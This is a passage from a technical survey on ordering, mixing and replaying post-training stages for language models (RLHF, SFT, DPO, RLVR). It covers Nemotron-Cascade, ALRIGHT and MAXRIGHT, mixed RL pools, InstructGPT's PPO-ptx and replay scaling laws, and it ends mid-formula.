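The large pipelines provide little direct evidence about order, because a full run is too expensive to repeat in several arrangements:

| Pipeline | Position of RLHF | Basis for the order |
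|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | First RL stage | The team tried RLHF after instruction following and after mathematics, but published no scores for either |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | After instruction following and distillation | Interference that the team observed, without a published comparison of orders |
| Rufus-Air | Last | An argument about exploitable rewards |

In Rufus-Air, reasoning training comes before instruction-following training, an order based on earlier experiments with other models. Chang and colleagues later found some support for this order, because instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint.

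Smaller studies have varied the order directly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models with GRPO on three kinds of reasoning problem in all six possible orders. One set of runs used mathematics, science and puzzles, and another used mathematics, science and logic. In both sets, orders that put mathematics before science consistently beat those that put it after.

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) splits software repair into finding the faulty code, reproducing the fault and writing a fix. A model trained in that order solved 16.4% of the test problems, compared with 11.4% for the reverse order. Training on reproducing the fault first, then finding it, then fixing it gave 12.6%. Fixing came last in both this order and the best one, so the earlier stages also affect how much the model learns from the last one.

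These two studies cover closely related skills that can build on one another. They provide little evidence about conflicting objectives such as preference and strict instruction following.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looks at training methods instead of subjects. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. RLVR could make a model much stronger but cause later distillation to damage it. SFT and distillation could produce equally accurate checkpoints that responded very differently to later RLVR, which fits Kang and colleagues' results with SFT checkpoints.

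### Why the order matters at all

For a single small step on each objective, the order hardly matters. With the gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and the curvature matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ at the starting weights, a step on $A$ followed by a step on $B$ ends at almost the same point as the reverse. The gap between the two results is about

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B).$$

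Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0. Objective $A$ has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which is minimized at $w=1$, and objective $B$ has the loss $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$, which is minimized at $w=-1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on $A$ followed by one on $B$ moves the weight to $-0.01$, and the reverse order moves it to $+0.01$. But if each stage runs until it converges, the weight ends at $-1$ when $B$ comes last and at $+1$ when $A$ does.

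Two real objectives rarely conflict this completely, and a network with billions of weights can usually satisfy both to some degree. Still, the example shows why a very short trial can miss a serious conflict, and why RLHF near the end of a pipeline might be safe for 30 steps but not for 800.

### Measuring pairs of stages

Both Nemotron-Cascade orders are consistent with one practical rule, though they look contradictory. Developers should measure how much each stage harms the skill the other one trains, and run the more harmful stage first so that the other can repair the damage.

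To do this for stages $A$ and $B$, they start from the same checkpoint and run $A$ then $B$, and separately $B$ then $A$. Let $d_A$ be the drop in skill $A$ when $B$ follows it, and $d_B$ the drop in skill $B$ when $A$ follows it. Points on different benchmarks aren't equally important, so each drop needs dividing by the largest one the developers would accept, $t_A$ or $t_B$. Stage $A$ should go first if

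$$\frac{d_A}{t_A} < \frac{d_B}{t_B}.$$

In the first Nemotron-Cascade, instruction-following training lowered the ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, and RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 20.7. If the developers would accept a loss of 3 points on either benchmark, the loss from the second stage is 0.7 times the acceptable amount with RLHF first and 6.9 times with instruction following first, so RLHF should go first. The 6.9 is only a rough guide, because the team published the effect of RLHF on the SFT checkpoint, not on one that had already been through instruction-following training. In the second Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF apparently reduced instruction following very little, so the same rule puts instruction-following training first.

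If both ratios are above 1, neither order is good enough, and the developers need to train the two objectives together or restore the lost skill afterwards. If both are far below 1, they can choose the order for other reasons, such as cost. They should also compare the final scores from the two orders, not just the losses, since one stage can make the next more effective, as mathematics seems to do for science.

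Testing pairs of stages takes much less compute than testing whole sequences. Five stages have 120 possible orders but only 10 pairs, and testing both orders of every pair takes 25 stage runs, five for the first stages and 20 for the second. Each trial should run close to its planned length, because damage can grow faster than the number of steps. The measurements also need repeating when the SFT data, the reward model or the training mode changes. The most promising sequence still needs a full test, because pair tests can't detect losses that build up over several stages.

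The order of stages can't protect an ability that no later stage trains. Each stage of equation or programming practice may weaken the study assistant's refusals a little, and rearranging those stages mostly changes when the damage happens. The main results for both Nemotron-Cascade models include no test of refusals, so they are evidence about how well those orders work for capabilities and instruction following, but not for safety. The second model's RLHF prompts included safety examples, but it was later trained on long documents, code and software engineering, so refusals still need to be tested after the last stage.

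## Training several objectives together instead of in sequence

When training two skills in sequence doesn't keep both at an acceptable level in either order, developers can train them together. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and two losses, $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the first loss, and then on the second until it converges, gives $\theta = 1$, where the losses are 1 and 0. Training on both losses at once, weighted equally, gives $\theta = 0.5$, where each loss is 0.25.

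Here joint training only divides the error between the two objectives, and stopping the second stage halfway would give the same result. With more weights, joint training can do better. Suppose a model has weights $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and the losses are $(a-1)^2$ and $(a+b)^2$. Training on the first loss gives $a=1$ and $b=0$. Training on the second then lowers both weights by 0.5, which brings the second loss to 0 but raises the first to 0.25. Joint training reaches $a=1$ and $b=-1$, where both losses are 0. Stopping the second stage early could not produce this result.

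Developers can combine objectives in four ways:

| Design | What happens in an update | Example for the study assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted loss | The losses are added with fixed weights | Worked solutions and preference pairs in every update |
| Alternating batches | Each update uses one objective, and training switches often | A batch of worked solutions, then a batch of preference pairs |
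| A mixed pool of RL tasks | One batch holds prompts from many tasks, each with its own checker | Equations, format instructions and refusals in the same batch |
| One combined reward | Several criteria score the same response | An explanation scored for clarity and for staying under a word limit |

### Joint training with SFT and DPO

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argued that running SFT and DPO one after the other leads to a worse trade-off than training on both. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the DPO loss is

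$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is meant to limit drift, but the loss compares the trained model with it only on the preference data. Fernando and colleagues argue that the reference model therefore can't prevent the trained model from forgetting SFT examples, which come from a different distribution.

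They measure how far a model is from the best trade-off for a chosen weight $\lambda$:

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\bigl[\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\bigr].$$

In the one-weight example with $\lambda = 0.5$, sequential training ends with a weighted loss of 0.5. The minimum is 0.25, so the gap is 0.25.

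The theorem shows that for some datasets this gap stays above a constant however long both stages run, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT in a simplified model, where each possible output has fixed features and training changes only how the model weights them. It shows that such datasets exist, but not that ordinary datasets behave this way. The result also applies only to long stages, so it doesn't rule out a good result from stopping early.

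They propose two algorithms that alternate between the objectives. ALRIGHT picks one at random for each step, DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise, so its average update equals that of the weighted loss. In the simplified model, its gap after $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. That bound is about five times smaller after 10,000 steps than after 100.

MAXRIGHT trains whichever objective is further behind. It compares

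$$\lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{DPO}}) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where the starred values are the losses that the model reaches when it trains on one objective alone. If DPO is 0.2 above its best loss and SFT is 0.5 above, MAXRIGHT trains SFT when $\lambda = 0.5$. When $\lambda = 0.75$, the two numbers are 0.15 and 0.125, so it trains DPO.

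Fernando and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Llama-3-8B on 24,000 instruction examples written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs. The sequential runs started with SFT and split four epochs between the stages. The table gives the percent accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, followed by the percentage of responses that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the dataset's preferred response.

| Method | Three quarters SFT | Half and half | Three quarters DPO |
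|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Weighted loss | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

The two new methods raised win rates by 20 to 31 points. Their effect on MMLU was small and inconsistent. The largest gain was 2.8 points, and two of the six scores were lower than those from sequential training.

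Models whose last stage was preference training did worst on preference prompts, probably because the win rate mostly measures how much they retained from SFT. GPT-4 wrote the SFT responses, which are detailed, while the preferred responses in the preference data are often short and casual. A GPT-4 judge may well favour the detailed style. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what goes in a tackle box. The sequential model gives a few clipped phrases about lures and hooks, while the jointly trained models list the equipment properly. If so, the gap is good evidence of forgetting but weak evidence that joint training teaches human preferences better.

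The comparison also favours the joint runs because they could stop once they reached a target trade-off, which the team had found with a separate run, while the sequential runs had no such stopping rule. A shorter DPO stage might have kept more of the SFT style.

The weighted loss took up to 58% longer to train than the sequential method, because every update calculates both losses. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training. To save time, MAXRIGHT compared the objectives only every tenth step. When the team tried comparing them every 1,000 steps on a smaller model, training swung back and forth between the objectives and ended far from the target. MAXRIGHT also needs a run on each objective alone to find that objective's best loss, though developers can reuse those results for other values of $\lambda$.

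### Later work on SFT and preferences

Later work has kept the weighted loss despite its cost. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains smaller models on long reasoning from stronger ones, still begins with SFT but then uses

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

in the DPO stage, to keep the model's reasoning consistent. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* also lists a method called unified fine-tuning, which turns instruction tuning and preference training into a single objective.

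A fixed $\alpha$ doesn't keep a fixed balance, however. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-(1-\sigma(h))\,\beta\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\bigr].$$

The part for $y^+$ is an SFT gradient with a changing weight. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) traces this decomposition through several earlier studies. The factor $1-\sigma(h)$ is 0.5 at the start, when $h = 0$, and falls to about 0.05 once the model separates a pair by $h = 3$. The gradient of the added SFT loss has no factor that depends on $h$, so this loss may come to dominate late in training even though $\alpha$ hasn't changed.

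Joint training also matters less when the objectives agree. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models to detect paraphrases with SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. Accuracy ranged only from 89.5% to 90.1%, and the best result came from running SFT nearly to convergence before DPO. The preferred response in this task is the correct label, so DPO is unlikely to undo what the model learned from SFT. The runs varied from 10 to 15 epochs, which makes such small differences in accuracy hard to interpret.

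### A mixed pool of RL tasks

GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so one batch can hold prompts from many tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters (12 billion active per token) trained this way on 21 environments. Each environment is a set of tasks with a way to score responses, and together they cover mathematics, code, science, chat, safety, instruction following, long documents, puzzles and tool use. Every update used 256 prompts with 16 responses each, so if the environments had equal shares, each would have contributed about 12 prompts.

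Training on all 21 environments together was meant to prevent regressions, since every update is based on all the tasks. NVIDIA reports stable gains from the full pool and severe regressions on other benchmarks when the model trained on a single environment, but gives no figures for the regressions. Single-domain stages did much less damage in the first Nemotron-Cascade. Some of the 21 environments may be narrower than those stages, which would make training on them alone more harmful, but this can't be determined from the report.

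Two of the environments concern safety. One discourages the model from refusing harmless requests that merely look dangerous, and the other trains it to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. For a study assistant, the best argument for a mixed pool is probably that if training on equations starts to weaken the model's refusals, the safety prompts in the same batches can correct the change before it grows.

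NVIDIA kept full software engineering tasks out of the pool because they need longer contexts and take much longer to run, which would have held up the rest of each batch. Generating new responses while the previous update is still running reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it. A separate stage also let the team choose batch settings that suit long tasks. As preparation, the pool included a simpler version in which the model writes a software fix in a single step.

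The reason for a separate RLHF stage at the end is less clear. NVIDIA says it improves instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. But the preference reward model was already scoring responses throughout the mixed stage, so the final stage gave preferences extra weight rather than introducing them. Both separate stages come after the mixed stage and lack most of its tasks, so they could still erode what the model learned there. The model's main results include no refusal test that would reveal such a loss.

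Yang and colleagues trained one stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 on a smaller pool that was 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. They combined these tasks because doing so made no benchmark worse and because the responses took similar times to generate and check. They trained a later stage on long documents alone because adding other domains hurt unrelated benchmarks.

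That result is surprising, because including other tasks in the batch should normally protect other skills. It also differs from NVIDIA's experience with Nemotron 3 Super, whose pool included long documents. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 stage came after RLHF and lasted only about 30 steps, so the added tasks may have disturbed a balance the model had just reached. Yang and colleagues give no figures or explanation, so their finding is best treated as a reason to test each addition to a pool.

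The closest to a direct comparison is between two models built from the same pretrained checkpoint. Nemotron 3 Nano trained on its verifiable tasks together, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 used mostly separate stages and distillation. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench against Nano's 68.3%, and 82.9% on IFBench against 71.5%. Nano was slightly ahead on a tool-use benchmark and on translation. Yang and colleagues credit their training pipeline for Nemotron-Cascade 2's results, but the two models also had different SFT data. On AIME 2025, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 92.4% and Nano 89.1%, but Nemotron-Cascade 2's SFT checkpoint had already reached about 92%. Nearly all of that lead therefore existed before RL began, so it isn't evidence for or against mixing the tasks.

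### One reward with two criteria

A mixed pool trains clarity on some prompts and word limits on others, so the model may learn to neglect each one where nobody checks it. A combined reward applies both to the same response. Wang and colleagues used one in the instruction-following stage of the Nemotron-Cascade models that always reason before answering. Let $R$ be the preference reward model's score for a response, and let $z$ be that score after subtracting the average for the group of responses and dividing by the standard deviation. The reward is

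$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response passes the instruction check,} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the study assistant has to summarise a chemistry chapter in under 300 words. One response has 280 words and a preference score one standard deviation above the group's average, so it earns $1 + \sigma(1) \approx 1.73$. Another is better written, at two standard deviations above average, but has 340 words, so it earns 0. A poorly written response within the limit, at one standard deviation below average, earns about 1.27.

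Because $\sigma(z)$ is always between 0 and 1, a passing response always scores higher than a failing one. Adding the two scores without the condition would also preserve that ranking, but when every response in a group fails, GRPO would reward the best-written failure. With the condition, all the rewards in such a group are 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When every response passes, the preference score still separates them, so the model can learn to write better even from a prompt that would be useless with the instruction check alone.

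The combined reward limited the conflict between preference and instruction following but didn't remove it. In the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stage raised IFEval by 37.8 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.6. In the 14-billion-parameter model, IFEval rose by 25.1 points and ArenaHard fell by 2.9. Wang and colleagues don't report how much ArenaHard fell with the instruction check alone, so the size of the combined reward's benefit is unknown.

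A combined reward also takes more compute, because a 72-billion-parameter reward model has to score the responses. Yang and colleagues dropped the reward model from instruction-following training in Nemotron-Cascade 2 because later stages restored the preference scores. A combined reward is more useful when no later stage restores those scores.

### Interleaving SFT and RL

A model can't learn from a prompt through GRPO if all its responses fail, but it can still learn from a worked solution through SFT. This is one reason to run the two together. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* describes a growing group of methods that do this. It cites findings that SFT followed by RL doesn't consistently beat RL alone, because the SFT stage can disrupt established behaviour or cause overfitting. The paper's own method also combines the two,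 but is designed to need far fewer supervised examples.

SFT on outside responses can bring its usual forgetting into the RL run. *GTA* deals with this by dropping the SFT part of conflicting updates. NVIDIA instead used a method called PivotRL for the tool-use tasks in Nemotron 3 Super. PivotRL takes recorded expert runs from the SFT data and picks out the turns where the model is uncertain what to do next. The model then proposes its own action and is rewarded for how well it matches the expert's, so a similar action can earn credit even if the wording differs. NVIDIA says this made training much more efficient and avoided the losses in other domains that SFT causes, but gives no figures.

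To test whether interleaving SFT and RL is better than running them in sequence, the fair baseline is SFT on the same worked solutions, followed by RL. RL alone is not a fair baseline because it doesn't use those solutions. The checkpoint where RL starts also matters. Kang and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the best SFT score is often not the best starting point for RL, and a badly chosen one will make interleaving look better than it is.

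Compute is harder to match than data. An RL update of the size used for Nemotron 3 Super needs 4,096 new responses, while an SFT update needs none. An interleaved run in which half the updates are SFT therefore generates half as many responses as an RL run with the same number of updates. Matching the number of updates gives the RL run more compute, while matching computing time gives the interleaved run more updates. A study should report both the number of responses and the total computing time, and tune the learning rate separately for each method, because a lower rate alone can greatly reduce forgetting.

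### When mixing fails

Joint training can't satisfy two rewards that favour opposite behaviours on the same prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of concise answers and detailed step-by-step reasoning. In the one-weight example, if developers will accept a loss of at most 0.1 on each objective, the joint solution exceeds that limit on both, while sequential training meets it on one. A signal in the prompt can help, such as a setting that lets users choose between a short answer and full working. The model can then learn two behaviours instead of a compromise, but developers still have to check that training in one mode doesn't weaken the other.

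Long responses can crowd out short ones. In SFT for Nemotron 3 Super, a single stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The loss averaged over all the output tokens in a batch, so a conversation with 10,000 output tokens had 100 times the weight of one with 100. NVIDIA added a second stage that first averages within each conversation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B}\left(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t}\right),$$

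where $B$ is the batch, $n_c$ is the number of output tokens in conversation $c$ and $\ell_{c,t}$ is the loss on token $t$. Both conversations then have equal weight, and this restored performance on short outputs while keeping the reasoning that the model had learned.

In RL, a task can dominate because its difficulty suits the model. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of prompts from two tasks, and the model solves one task 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. With 16 responses per prompt, nearly every group from the easier task has both right and wrong responses, compared with about 15% of groups from the harder one. The easier task therefore supplies nearly seven times as many useful groups from the same number of prompts.

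Tasks may also need different settings. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ for code and $2$ to $2.5\times10^{-6}$ for mathematics, and a single update can't use both. They also gave a reward of −1 to mathematics responses that switched languages, but used 0 for code because the penalty hurt performance there. They suspect that when no response in a group was both correct and in one language, the penalty taught the model to prefer incorrect responses that stayed in one language. Developers can keep separate reward rules for tasks in the same pool, but they have to find out which tasks need them.

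The study assistant could reasonably be trained on equations, format instructions, refusals and unanswerable questions in one pool, because responses to them are fairly quick to check. Its developers should record the average reward and the share of useful groups for each task, and add prompts for any task that gives too little signal. If one reward keeps falling while another rises, more prompts may not help, and they should look for prompts on which the two rewards conflict.

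## Replaying data from earlier stages

Joint training needs the data, checkers and reward models for every objective at once. Developers often don't have them, because an earlier stage finished months ago or another company ran it. They can still use replay, mixing a little of the old data into the new stage. Most of each batch then trains the model on the new task, and the rest corrects it when it drifts on an old one.

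Developers have to choose what to replay, how much of it, and whether to keep the original responses or generate new ones.

| Material | What developers need | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The original text or something similar | Knowledge, languages, reading |
| SFT examples | Prompts and responses | Formats, tone, conversation |
| RL prompts | Prompts and the old checker or reward model | Skills that a score can measure |
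| Safety examples | Harmful requests with refusals, and harmless ones that look similar with answers | Refusals, without refusing too much |

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues used replay in 2022 to reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax. They called the method PPO-ptx, after the RL algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) and the pretraining text they mixed in. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(z)\bigr].$$

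The first part is the usual RLHF objective with its KL penalty written out, where $x$ is a customer's prompt, the reference model is the SFT checkpoint and $\beta = 0.02$. The last term is the pretraining objective with a weight of $\gamma = 27.8$, where $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data.

For every response it wrote, the model trained on eight pretraining passages, about 2 million over the whole run. This doubled the training time. With four passages per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32 passages, human ratings improved in early experiments, but training took several times as long.

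The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter model, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

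Replay recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. But without worked examples, the DROP score rose only from 13.08 to 15.23, close to the score after SFT and far below GPT-3's. Pretraining text seems to have restored the model's ability to read a passage but not its tendency to answer in a few words.

The team also tried a stronger KL penalty, a simpler alternative to replay, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and used GPT-3 itself as the reference. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell a lot. On the same model, replay with $\gamma$ of at least 20 reversed both declines and reduced the reward less. The penalty probably fell short because it compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on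 those while drifting on reading passages that never appear in training.

Replay also made models less truthful on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common myths. PPO-ptx gave fewer true answers than plain RLHF at all three model sizes and with all three prompts. For the largest model, true answers fell from 75.5% to 71.2% with a plain question-and-answer prompt. With a prompt that also told the model to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, they fell from 94.4% to 61.0%. Internet text contains many of these myths, so replaying it may have partly undone the effect of RLHF.

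### How small a share can be

Later work on SFT suggests that much less replay can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics exercises. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text and made pretraining text 0 to 5% of the mix. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, with an average error of about 0.5%:

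$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of pretraining text. The team fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that a 1% share prevents the model from forgetting its pretraining data. Their formula supports a somewhat weaker claim. Replay divides the middle term by $(1+Bp)^\alpha$. For scientific papers, where $B = 544$ and $\alpha = 0.74$, a 1% share gives

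$$(1 + 5.44)^{0.74} \approx 4,$$

so about a quarter of that term is left. For Wikipedia about half is left, and for mathematics exercises less than a twentieth.

Replay reduces the predicted increase more for the smallest model than for the largest. After fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula's middle term is 0.62 without replay and 0.16 with 1% replay for the smallest model, compared with 0.05 and 0.01 for the largest. Replay does not reduce the constant $E$, which is about 0.06, so most of the increase predicted for the largest model remains even with replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the constant learning rate in fine-tuning, which undoes some of the benefit of the low rate at the end of pretraining.

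The two small examples used for joint training also show why replaying 1% old data can be enough to protect abilities that the new task disturbs incidentally, but is almost useless for abilities that directly conflict with it. With two weights and the losses $(a-1)^2$ and $(a+b)^2$, any share of the old loss above zero eventually brings both losses to zero, although a small share takes many steps. With one weight and the losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, a 1% share of the first gives $\theta = 0.99$, where the old loss is 0.98, compared with 1 without replay.

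The 1% figure also comes from fairly small models and short stages, and it measures only loss on pretraining text. A model could lose its refusal behavior with almost no change in that loss. The team evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the new text, so a model trained past that point would forget more.

In a stage of 100 million tokens, 1% is 1 million tokens, or about 2,000 chat examples of 500 tokens each. If the developers have 100 million tokens of new data and want to use all of it, they have to add slightly more:

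| Share of the mix | Replay in a stage of 100 million tokens | Replay added to 100 million new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 1.01 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| 10% | 10 million | 11.1 million |
| 25% | 25 million | 33.3 million |
| 50% | 50 million | 100 million |

These figures are shares of tokens, which can be very different from shares of examples. If worked solutions average 2,000 tokens and replayed chats average 200, chats that make up 10% of the examples make up only about 1% of the tokens.

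The replayed text should also be varied. Bethune and colleagues limited the pool of pretraining text for their smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A tiny pool worked well in short runs, but in long runs the model trained on the same text so many times that it memorised it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose. With a 1% replay share, a 100-million-token stage would repeat a 32,000-token pool about 31 times.

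### Replay that also helps the new task

Replayed data takes up part of every batch, but in Bethune and colleagues' runs, shares of up to 5% had little effect on performance on the new task, and sometimes improved it slightly when new data were scarce. Kotha and Liang (2026) found larger benefits in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*.

The models had 150 million parameters and trained first on ordinary web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Every run had the same number of training steps, so more replay meant a shorter first stage. The benefit of replay is measured as data efficiency, which is how many times more new data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. With the best share of replay, it ranged from 1.09 for code to 1.87 for the task that benefited most.

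Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the target data in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of that data into the first stage, replay stopped helping and sometimes increased the loss. They suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit a small dataset.

They then tried replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, whose original training data aren't public. For web navigation, they replayed public instruction data, which raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%. This worked better than replaying demonstrations from another web navigation dataset. For Basque, they mixed public web text into 200 million Basque tokens and gained up to 2% on a reasoning test. A rough substitute can therefore be useful to a team that has lost its old data or never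 had it.

But Kotha and Liang measured only the new task, so their results don't show how much forgetting the substitutes prevent. If a developer keeps all the new data, a replay share of $\rho$ also multiplies the number of training steps by $1/(1-\rho)$. A 25% share makes training a third longer, and a 50% share doubles it. The extra steps are usually manageable in SFT but could be a problem for RL, where the model also has to generate the responses.

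### Original or newly generated responses

If the old prompts are available but the responses are not, developers can sample new responses from the checkpoint that the stage starts from. The average SFT loss on such samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] = H(\pi_{\text{old}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

In self-generated replay, the new model trains on samples from the old checkpoint. The expected loss on these samples is the old checkpoint's entropy, $H(\pi_{\text{old}})$, plus the new model's KL divergence from it. The entropy doesn't depend on the new weights, so training minimises the divergence. The average gradient is zero at the start of the stage, when the two models are identical, and replay counteracts drift only once it begins. InstructGPT's KL penalty also grows with drift, but it is computed on the new stage's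 prompts rather than the old ones.

Replaying original responses from people or other models can shift the model away from the old checkpoint's behaviour, starting at the first step, because the model may never have learned to write exactly like them. These responses have an advantage over self-generated ones when the old checkpoint was poor at something, since self-generated replay preserves its mistakes along with its skills. A small set of self-generated samples also only roughly represents the old checkpoint's whole distribution. If the stage repeats the set many times, the model may memorise those texts.

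Jupiter-N, a 120-billion-parameter model from the British company Locai Labs, combines both kinds of response. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes how the company fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super on Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. Since NVIDIA had published its post-training data, the mix could include some of the original examples:

| Replayed material | Source of the responses | Examples | Tokens |
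|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and instructions | Nemotron 3 Super, before fine-tuning | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| Long reasoning | Nemotron 3 Super, before fine-tuning | 2,060 | 3.3 million |
| Instruction-following chat | NVIDIA's original post-training data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |

The self-generated chats include responses with and without visible reasoning, so that the model keeps both modes. Replay made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because 30,000 long terminal sessions supplied most of the text. Replay's true share of the tokens could be higher if sessions longer than the 2,048-token training sequences were cut off, but the report doesn't specify whether they were cut off or split.

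With reasoning switched on, the finished model scored 52.7% on a terminal benchmark, against 43.6% for Nemotron, a difference of five tasks out of 55. IFEval stayed at 90.2%, IFBench rose from 69.7% to 73.8%, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, went from 93.6% to 94.0%. Drayson credits replay for preserving these skills, but there was no full-size run without replay. The gentle training may also have limited forgetting, since it used low-rank adapters, a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and one pass through the data.

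Trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model are more informative about replay, though Drayson also changed other settings between runs. Without self-generated replay, IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and GSM8K from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replayed chats and instructions, IFEval fell only to 88.2%, but GSM8K fell to 81.1%. When Drayson later added Welsh conversations, the IFEval score without reasoning fell from about 80% to 76.9%, even with replay. Because of these losses, Drayson decided to include NVIDIA's original instruction data in the full-size run.

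### Replay during RLVR

RL makes one of these choices easier. When developers replay an RL prompt, the current model writes a new response and the old checker scores it, so the model isn't limited by outdated responses. Developers instead have to decide how much weight to give each reward.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, studied this with two Qwen models that process both images and text. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on visual reasoning problems, its score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the region of an image that matches a description. They describe the forgetting as significant, but the model's score fell on only one other of their nine benchmarks, a test of reading text in images, and by less than a point.

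Their method, RECAP, replays general tasks alongside the reasoning problems and adjusts the weight of each objective during training. Some of the replayed tasks use RL rewards, and others use ordinary SFT. For objective $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the average loss over the last $W$ steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ the average over the $W$ steps before that, and $\sigma_k$ a measure of how much the loss varied over both periods. The method calculates

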